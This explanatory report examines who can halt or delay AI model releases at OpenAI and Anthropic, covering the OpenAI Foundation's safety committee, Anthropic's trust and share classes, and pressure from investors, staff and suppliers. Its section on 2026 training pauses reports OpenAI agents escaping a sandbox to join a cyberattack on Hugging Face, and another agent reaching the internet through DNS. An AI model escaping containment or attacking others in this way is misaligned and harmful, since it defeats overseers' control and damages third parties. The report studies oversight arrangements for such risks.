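Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement's annual training on the directors' duties to each board is meant to counter this. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

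Altman is the only director who works for the company, but others have business ties to it. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that OpenAI's website profiles as a customer. A customer might want new models quickly, though it would also suffer if they were unsafe. The company's board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

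The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a long delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it had planned to give away over the following year. Its directors would not lose that money personally. The mission-only rule requires them to disregard the loss when they act for the company, though they would still know how much medical research the money could have funded.

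Kolter is better placed to refuse because he chairs the SSC and has no duty to the company's shareholders. Under the agreement with California, the Foundation had a year to have at least one more director who sits only on its own board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano once led work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) at OpenAI and is now a senior adviser at the U.S. government's AI testing center. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

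His appointment matters more on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) than on the nonprofit's full board, where directors who also sit on the company's board still outnumber him and Kolter. Before he joined, Kolter was the only SSC member who was not also a director of the company whose releases the committee reviewed.

The full board could also replace Kolter. The agreements name him only as the committee's first chair under the new structure, and his successor would have to be a director who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Only Christiano now qualifies, but a shared director could qualify by leaving the company's board. If the committee's formal powers stayed the same, the Foundation might not have to tell California about replacing him.

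### Who approves a release, and whether the committee has refused one

Inside OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates has the final say on a release, according to Stokel-Walker. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions.

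The framework describes the committee as an overseer, while the agreement with California gives it something close to a right of approval. The difference would matter if Altman and the committee disagreed just before a launch. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval, it must wait for an answer; otherwise, the committee has to find out about the launch and intervene. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question, and it last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring.

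Kolter's testimony in Musk's suit on May 12, 2026 is the best evidence of how the committee works. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that the committee had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

The committee has delayed releases, while no one at xAI, Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence is known to have delayed one against the chief executive's wishes. The committee is not known to have blocked a release permanently or overruled an executive who refused to wait. Kolter said it "requested" the delays, and management apparently agreed each time. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or it may never have asked for anything that would cost the company much money. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing which models it delayed, for how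 long and why.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. This accurately described who employs the researchers, but a committee without staff has to rely on the company's own account of its models.

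Another outside check comes from California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes them for breaking it. OpenAI uses its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose and says it will also keep using the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain considers the newer document weaker because it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of capability, and largely covers models that OpenAI releases to others. If that promise is missing, the state could not use this law to penalize OpenAI merely for breaking it.

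### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's most serious safety failures of 2026 happened before release. In July thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and hundreds joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain's account, based on OpenAI's technical report, describes several missed chances to stop them. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

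Employees well below board level made these decisions. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about them, and the committee could not have stopped a test it didn't know about. Its powers may also be less clear at this stage. The agreement lets the committee require measures up to and including halting a release, but doesn't mention halting a training run. The committee could argue that its general authority over safety in "model development" covers training, and that a pause is another safety measure.

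In late July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

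The second pause followed another escape on September 20. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether while it closed the gap (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On October 23 the company described its strengthened containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had resumed.

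OpenAI does not appear to have said who ordered either pause. In its August announcement, it said only that "we" paused and did not mention the SSC. Micah Carroll, who leads some of OpenAI's work on preparing for severe risks, explained the September pause on social media but did not say whose decision it was. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which is a different task from ordering a halt.

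The most likely explanation is that management ordered both pauses. The Preparedness Framework gives such decisions to OpenAI's leaders, and the company would have had good reason to mention the committee if it had stepped in. If this inference is right, the pauses show that OpenAI's executives will accept what the company called "great cost and delays" after a public embarrassment. They are little evidence of whether the Foundation could impose such a pause on unwilling executives.

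OpenAI has also given some employees authority to stop work without waiting for an executive. Under the August rules, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the new procedures call for these teams to pause the run immediately if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They can act much faster than any board committee, but they work for the company, which can rewrite the rule or overrule them the next day.

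### Musk's lawsuit and a possible stock market listing

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, tried to enforce its founding promise himself. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity" to enrich themselves. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the 2025 restructuring reversed and both men removed from their posts. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

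The trial produced useful testimony about safety, but the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI was safe. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December.

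The restructuring and the Foundation's powers under it therefore stand. The case also shows how few people can enforce a nonprofit's promises. Musk had an unusual claim as a founder and donor and could afford years of litigation. After his defeat, the two attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear route to court over OpenAI's mission, and neither is known to have accused the company of breaking its commitments.

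OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still appoint every director through its Class N shares. The Foundation would also have to approve any new kind of share, sold to the public, that carried a vote on directors. If the listing required a material cut in the rights of Class N shares, California would get 21 days' notice.

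Listing would give many more shareholders the right to sue over the company's public benefit. A plaintiff now needs roughly $15 billion worth of shares, based on the valuation of about $770 billion that the Foundation's $200 billion stake implies. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. Those shareholders would still face the generous standard from *Drakes Landing*, but they would probably learn more than outsiders know today. A prospectus would have to explain who controls the company and might have to include the contract behind the SSC's right of approval.

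## Does Anthropic's trust still control the company after its stock market listing?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can still elect four of its seven directors now that Anthropic is listed. But this majority is not fully secure. The co-founders control the other three seats, and if they dislike the trust's choice for one particular seat, a board committee can put that choice to an employee vote. If the employees sided with the co-founders, the trust could rely on only three directors.

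Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, so trustees who want to replace a director are not voting on their own jobs. This gives the trust one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

### How the trust was meant to work

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and shareholders normally choose a PBC's directors. In 2023 Anthropic changed its charter to create Class T shares and gave all of them to a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures", when a decision might affect people far beyond Anthropic.

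Under the original design, the trust's Class T stock elected a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It has had the right to elect four since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The trust is supposed to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose their successors by majority vote and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times. A trustee who wants to stay therefore needs the support of the other trustees, not of Anthropic's managers or investors.

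The founders helped select the first trustees, who then chose their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence has probably weakened since 2023, because only one of the original five trustees still serves.

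That trustee is the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

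The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees' backgrounds support that view. Their experience of financial crises or military risk may help them resist pressure from management, but they would still need someone to explain whether a worrying test result was serious. They can appoint directors who know more than they do, but so far they have mostly chosen senior business executives.

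### Empty seats and unpublished agreements

The trust has been slow to use its right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026, which seems to have brought the number of trust-elected directors to four for the first time. The other three were the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the technology executive Jay Kreps and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October.

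When the board had six directors, the trust had chosen three and shareholders had chosen the other three: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So for at least five months, Dario Amodei could have won any vote that split the board along those lines, even though the trust had the legal right to choose most of its members.

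In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee. By October he was no longer a trustee, and one of the trust's five places was empty. It was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Four trustees can tie in a vote, so two of them may be able to block the appointment of a fifth.

As of October 7, Anthropic also had not published the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, or a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. The voting agreement could restrict whom the trust appoints, and the trust agreement could contain conditions for dismissing trustees or closing the trust. An outsider who read only Anthropic's charter could therefore have overestimated the trust's freedom.

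Anthropic published far more when it applied to list its shares. Its filing had 33 exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and the company also filed its existing charter. It is unclear whether the trust agreement is among the exhibits, and later accounts of the trust rely on the prospectus's summary of its terms. That summary is more dependable than a page on Anthropic's website because investors can sue over a material falsehood in a registration statement, but it may still omit a clause that would matter in a dispute.

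### Five classes of shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, and trading was due to begin on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Investors, including seven technology companies that bought shares privately, paid nearly $120 billion, almost all of it to Anthropic. A shareholder needs $2 million worth of shares to sue over a listed PBC's public benefit, which is about 24,000 shares at the offering price.

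The offering separated ownership of Anthropic from control of it. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of its prospectus before pricing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
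| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote decides most matters that go to shareholders, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Class F has 50.1% of that vote. If every public investor opposed Daniela Amodei's re-election, she would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Class F keeps its 50.1% however many shares Anthropic sells, whereas Elon Musk's share of SpaceX's votes falls slightly when SpaceX issues more ordinary shares.

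A majority of the remaining founders must agree on how to vote to use this power. Besides the Amodeis, the founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Without that agreement, Class F generally splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Public investors would then decide the matter. Four of the seven founders must agree today, but if only three remained, two could direct a majority of the votes.

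Investors lost some influence in the listing. Holders of preferred shares had elected Razavi to a seat reserved for them, but the founders now decide who fills it. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no say in the general vote, so they cannot vote out a director who delays a model. They can still apply pressure as suppliers of computing power.

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to vote out the trust's four directors, whereas Musk can replace SpaceX's whole board. The four could order a delay, or even dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the founders could not reverse the decision by removing them. As long as all four agree and the trust keeps supporting them, Anthropic has a much stronger restraint on its founders than xAI or Thinking Machines Lab is known to have.

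### How employees can overrule the trust

For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and pass the decision to Anthropic's employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site TechCrunch, calls the person in this seat a "designated" director. The committee can also pass the decision to employees if the trust tries to remove this director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. Employees presumably vote with their Class E shares, which the co-founders cannot hold.

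Suppose the designated seat is empty and the trustees choose an AI safety researcher who wants longer testing before every release. If the nominating committee approves her, she joins the board, which then has four directors chosen by the trust. If the committee refuses, the employees vote, and she still joins if they back the trust's choice. If they also reject her, the trustees presumably have to find someone else, and until they do, the board has three directors chosen by the trust and three by the founders. If the chief executive can still break ties, Dario Amodei would then have the deciding vote.

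A disputed removal could be more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model could help an amateur make a weapon, and the designated director joins the founders' three directors in voting to release it. Even if the trust replaced its other three directors, it would lose by four votes to three unless it also removed the designated director. Poor judgment about risk probably isn't misconduct, so the committee could refuse, and the employees would decide. Anthropic might release the model before they finished voting.

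The trust can therefore count on only three seats in a serious dispute, the same number as the founders, and the employees may decide who has the majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is right if the outcome depends on the designated seat. But the employees have no known power to block the trust's other appointments, and they cannot choose a designated director whom the trust has not put forward.

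The nominating committee can challenge the trust, and how often disputes reach the employees depends on this committee. Co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Nasdaq allows a co-founder to sit on the committee because the trust can elect most of the board, which makes Anthropic a controlled company.

If the committee has several independent members, they could outvote the designated director. Boards normally appoint their committees by majority vote, so the trust's directors may also be able to change the committee's membership, unless the charter or a private agreement prevents them. They would have to do so before the designated director stopped voting with them.

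Nobody knows how Anthropic's employees would vote. OpenAI's staff helped force Sam Altman's return in 2023, and the report in 凤凰网 suggests that Anthropic has formally given its employees similar power. Employees who own shares may lose money if a model is delayed, and they may trust a chief executive they know more than trustees they have never met.

Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some will understand a test result better than any trustee. A formal staff vote would at least let them support the trust without resigning. It could also calm a crisis like OpenAI's, since a director who had survived the vote could claim the staff's backing. However, managers decide whom Anthropic hires, promotes and dismisses, so over several years they could change who votes, even without intending to weaken the trust.

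### How the founders' control and the trust could end

Class F disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The founders can also choose to give it up from November 2036, ten years after the listing. A founder can sell or give away up to 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Class F votes, so the founders could keep control long after most of their ownership is gone.

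After Class F ends, public shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. Anthropic's board would also split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so with seven directors, two or three would normally face election each year. An investor who wanted to remove a cautious director but had no legal grounds to do so might therefore have to wait up to three years. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after Class F ends, because no other single holder would have as much power over the board.

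The trust has no expiry date. According to 凤凰网, ordinary shareholders could end it with 85% of their votes, or the trust could decide to withdraw with the board's approval. If the 85% vote counts only Class A shares, Class F's 50.1% would not help the founders, but they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, that is roughly 10% of Anthropic and about 15% of Class A, excluding non-voting shares. With only Class A counted, the seven founders could nearly block the vote by themselves, and other investors would need either the founders' support or almost complete agreement among themselves to pass it.

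Their personal voting power will fall as they give shares away, since each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. But a donor can sometimes keep the votes on donated shares. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

According to the LessWrong post, the charter in force before the listing also let Anthropic convert Class T into ordinary shares only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. Class T would get a separate vote on any charter amendment that damaged its special rights, so the board and the founders should not be able to remove the trust's seats without the trust's agreement.

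Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) may be easier to remove. The founders' 50.1% would win the shareholder vote unless the charter sets a higher threshold. But the board must propose the change first, and the three directors the founders elect would need one more vote, possibly from the designated director. The trust could try to replace that director before the board acted, and the dispute might go to the employees.

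The prospectus also covers the case in which Class T passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That would stop them from openly ignoring the mission, but the new holder could still appoint four directors who gave it very little weight. Delaware's safe harbour would probably protect such directors in court.

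### The founders as stewards

Anthropic argues in its filing that its seven co-founders should have a majority of the general vote because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have said for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Investors who bought shares in November have made no such commitment, and the founders' votes prevent them from replacing three directors with people who want faster growth.

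The arrangement also has safeguards that SpaceX lacks. Musk controls SpaceX alone, whereas at least four of Anthropic's seven founders must currently agree. Directors the founders didn't choose can outvote them on the board. If the founders fall out badly, public shareholders get the deciding vote, although those shareholders may care less about safety than either side.

The founders still have a large financial stake in the company. At $83 a share, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and a founder who gave away 80% of them would still have $4 billion. The pledge reduces what founders could gain personally by releasing a risky model, but a higher share price would also give them more to donate. A founder might sincerely believe that the extra money would save more lives than delaying the release. The trustees have no such stake, so it matters whether they or the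 founders can win a disputed vote.

The argument for stewardship, like the case for Musk's or Murati's control, depends on the founders' judgment staying good for as long as Class F exists. If the founders become convinced that they must release a dangerous model before a competitor does, the public shareholders can't stop them, but the trust can if the designated director agrees or the employees support the trust.

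Outside experts have also noted that Anthropic has wide freedom to judge whether it serves the public. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, who thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also asked whether competition from Chinese models that answer almost any question would lead American companies to loosen their safeguards. Anthropic's charter contains no measure that a judge could use to decide whether the company had loosened its own too far.

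### Has the trust changed any decision?

Anthropic has already made at least one choice that it knew could be expensive. It sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in October 2026. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

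This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some business to keep a limit on how customers use Claude. It is much weaker evidence about whether the trust controls the company. Management stated and defended the company's position, and no public account appears to show that the trustees demanded it or that the trust's directors overruled anyone. When the dispute became public in early 2026, the trust had not yet appointed Narasimhan, so it had not filled all four of the seats it was entitled to.

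The structure may still have helped. Investors could not remove the trust's directors for supporting an expensive refusal, and PBC status gave the whole board a lawful reason to accept the cost. Dario Amodei may have felt safer refusing as a result. But the episode would have tested the trust only if Amodei had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms and the trust's directors had stopped him.

A change to Anthropic's safety policy is evidence for the opposite conclusion. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tests and protects its models as they become more capable. The new version dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally if the company's safeguards fell behind. The company argued that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones take the lead.

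Under the 2024 version of the policy, the board approved any changes after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the trustees had a chance to object but no veto. No public record appears to show whether they agreed with management or objected privately and lost. The people restrained by this commitment could rewrite it, and the trust did not stop them.

Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in the October filing, which he takes to mean that Anthropic will slow development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too. The filing also presents using AI to speed up AI research as central to the business, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that effort fails. A trustee who wanted a pause would therefore be opposing the plan investors had just put more than $100 billion into.

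So far the trust's visible decisions have been appointments. It also advises Anthropic's board and managers, and its advice may have prevented bad decisions that outsiders never heard about. Christiano's and Cuéllar's departures don't show that anyone ignored the trustees, because people leave such posts for many reasons. But the trust doesn't publish its advice or how the company responded, so outsiders can't verify its influence.

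### Who decides whether to release a model

The trust cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions make sense if the trust acts through its directors. It can replace at least three of them with people who promise to oppose a release.

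Anthropic's managers appear to make the initial decisions about model safety. The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final judgment on a model's dangers and safeguards to the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then informed the board and the trust. The board can overrule them under its general power to manage the company. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

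As at OpenAI, managers at Anthropic don't need the directors' approval for a launch. This matters when time is short, because the directors have to learn about a danger and act before the launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at least has a written right to halt a release and has formally requested delays. No comparable right or request is publicly known at Anthropic.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose both, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan also runs a company that must prove its products safe before it can sell them, which may be useful experience. The committee's authority is less clear. It may be able to demand test results and recommend delaying a release, but unless the board has given it the power to stop one, it would need to persuade a majority of the directors to do so.

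The trustees also need to know about a danger before they can act on it. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. That would give them time to speak to their directors, or replace some of them, before another company took possession of the model. Selling access to a new version of Claude does not obviously count as a transfer, so for an ordinary release the trustees may depend on what the managers choose to tell them.

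## Why does formal control give way to investors, staff and suppliers?

A legal right to stop a release is of little use if exercising it would ruin the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who refuse to. But both labs depend on investors, researchers and chip suppliers who can take their money, labor or chips elsewhere. OpenAI's directors lawfully dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him within days. Scholars disagree about whether formal control fails in this way at most companies with a mission, and about whether the people guarding the mission tend to do too little or too much.

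### Do the guardians do too little or too much?

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome. She gets the full price and feels hardly any responsibility. If most shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds, so boards that want to keep control start polluting before a bidder arrives. The remedies Hart and Zingales suggest, such as supervoting shares and boards like those of a charitable foundation, all take power from shareholders.

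*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both labs weakened their shareholders' control, then paid scarce researchers and suppliers partly in shares. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the lab by leaving. Its account of what happened inside OpenAI is openly speculative. Its forecast that labs will drift toward profit is also hard to test because it sets no date, so a lab that has kept its promises so far doesn't disprove it. If the theory is right, labs whose staff hold more of their wealth in company shares should drift faster, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

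The law professor Jesse Fried and the researcher Idan Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which overseers use their control in ways that hurt investors and defeat their own mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers as "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors. It points out that at OpenAI, Altman stayed and several of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company where guardians had a mission so sharply opposed to investors' interests, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Three companies are not many to generalize from, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

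Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". He accepted that directors whom investors cannot fire are less likely to do what investors want, but asked whether they are any more likely to choose what is best for society. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic's filing on a podcast, including what would make safety precautions last when they conflict starkly with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*). Protecting a director's job isn't enough to make precautions last, because she can still lack the money, staff or knowledge to act on a danger.

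In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, argues that these structures overlook, among other things, whether the people in control know enough to judge the risks. He distinguishes harm that managers do for profit from harm they do by mistake. Outsiders with no shares should cause less of the first kind but may cause more of the second. Losing control of an AI system that aims nuclear missiles would clearly be a catastrophe, but judging how likely that is takes technical skill, and a founder will usually know more than a trustee. A music recommender's software may be easy to understand while its effect on culture is hard to foresee, so an outsider who understands society may judge it better than the founder. A trustee who distrusts the founder may also block a safe product.

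Most of the risks that worry AI labs take technical skill to assess. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is a professor of machine learning, whereas Anthropic's trustees mostly have other expertise and depend more on the people they appoint.

Fan and Nguyen ask whether startups that write a public mission into their structure neglect ordinary good governance. They consider the new structures full of conflicts and would rather the law required a safety committee on the board. All these writers doubt that a founder's legal design is enough, but they disagree about why.

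### The next funding round

Venture capital funds usually pay a startup in stages, and their influence grows as its cash runs down. The startup can look for other investors, but if those who know it best refuse to invest more, outsiders will wonder why. Weiss notes that a fund could make its next payment conditional on the early release of an unsafe product. Fan and Nguyen write that new investors in a round at a lower valuation may even demand a new board. They cite NetScaler, a startup whose founder ended up with 3% of the company after the venture firm Sequoia acquired 60%.

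A director who cares only about the public may give in to this pressure too. Weiss shows why with a small example. Let V be a product's net value to society as it stands, and suppose an extra safety feature would add 10. An investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. The director can release the product, which is worth V to society, or let the company close, which is worth 0. Without the threat she could have added the feature and released a product worth V + 10. The threat therefore costs society

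max(V + 10, 0) − max(V, 0).

If V is −15, the product is harmful even with the feature, so she would refuse to release it with or without the threat. If V is −5, she lets the company close, and society loses the 5 that the safer version would have been worth. If V is 5, she releases the product without the feature, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added.

In this example, the investor can make her skip precautions on a product that is worth having anyway, but can't make her release one that she thinks does more harm than good, even by threatening the company's survival. This is some comfort when a model would plainly help people build weapons, but much less in the usual case, where a model is useful, its dangers are uncertain and the testers want six more months.

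OpenAI's restructuring shows that investors could overcome a restriction the company was willing to trade for money, but not one that also needed the consent of state officials who did not want the money. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investment company SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with one that had no cap. OpenAI removed the cap, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it keep the nonprofit in charge.

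That protection may weaken. In June 2026 a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement with it. They could refuse, but their decision would affect a large employer's finances.

Investors also bargain for formal rights. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation chooses the replacements. Before Anthropic's listing, some board decisions could require the approval of either 61% of the directors or one director elected by investors. The trust's four of seven seats make up 57% of the board, so its directors could not have made those decisions alone.

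A lab with plenty of cash is harder to threaten. Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion when it listed in November 2026, and its new shareholders cannot ask for their money back if a model is late. A lower share price would still make raising more money more expensive, so the listing has only postponed pressure from investors. Thinking Machines Lab lacks comparable cash and was still trying to close a large funding round in November, so investors have more leverage over it despite Mira Murati's extra votes.

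### Staff whose wealth is in shares

Employees paid only a salary have reason to want a steady employer, but those who also hold a large block of shares gain much more if a gamble succeeds. If it fails, a good AI researcher can soon find another job. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift*. If a delay cut a lab's value by 10%, an engineer with $5 million in its shares would lose $500,000, while a trustee with no shares would lose nothing.

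Money helps explain why so many employees threatened to leave OpenAI in 2023. After Altman's dismissal, investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered writing down their own stakes to zero. But the staff had other grievances, so the episode does not show how much the money mattered. Researchers can also leave for better pay without any dispute over safety, as several did at Thinking Machines in January 2026.

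Employees can stop directors from dismissing a popular chief executive by threatening to resign, because the directors could lose most of their staff. The same threat is less effective when directors withhold a model, since employees who leave cannot lawfully take the model with them and the directors still decide whether anyone may use it. Few people would resign over a six-month delay if they expected their shares to recover. However, researchers who want to move fast may leave one at a time, and the lab could gradually fall behind.

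Founders have similar leverage. Investors often choose a startup for its founders, and Weiss notes that they may be left with an empty shell if the founders leave early. Founders can use this leverage for or against safety. If Ilya Sutskever told Safe Superintelligence's investors that he would resign rather than release a dangerous model, they would probably listen, however many votes the charter gives him.

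### Suppliers who also own shares

Large technology companies supply much of the money and computing power that labs use. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups, according to figures that Weiss cites. These investors often have strategic goals, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

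A supplier that invests in a lab can get around a profit cap through its sales to the lab. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's processors. If half the price is profit, the chipmaker gets back $2.5 billion before the lab has sold anything. A limit on dividends or on the value of its shares in the lab would not limit that profit. Denying the chipmaker votes would not remove its influence either, because it can delay deliveries or offer the best terms to a competitor. *Amoral Drift* reports that Altman once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

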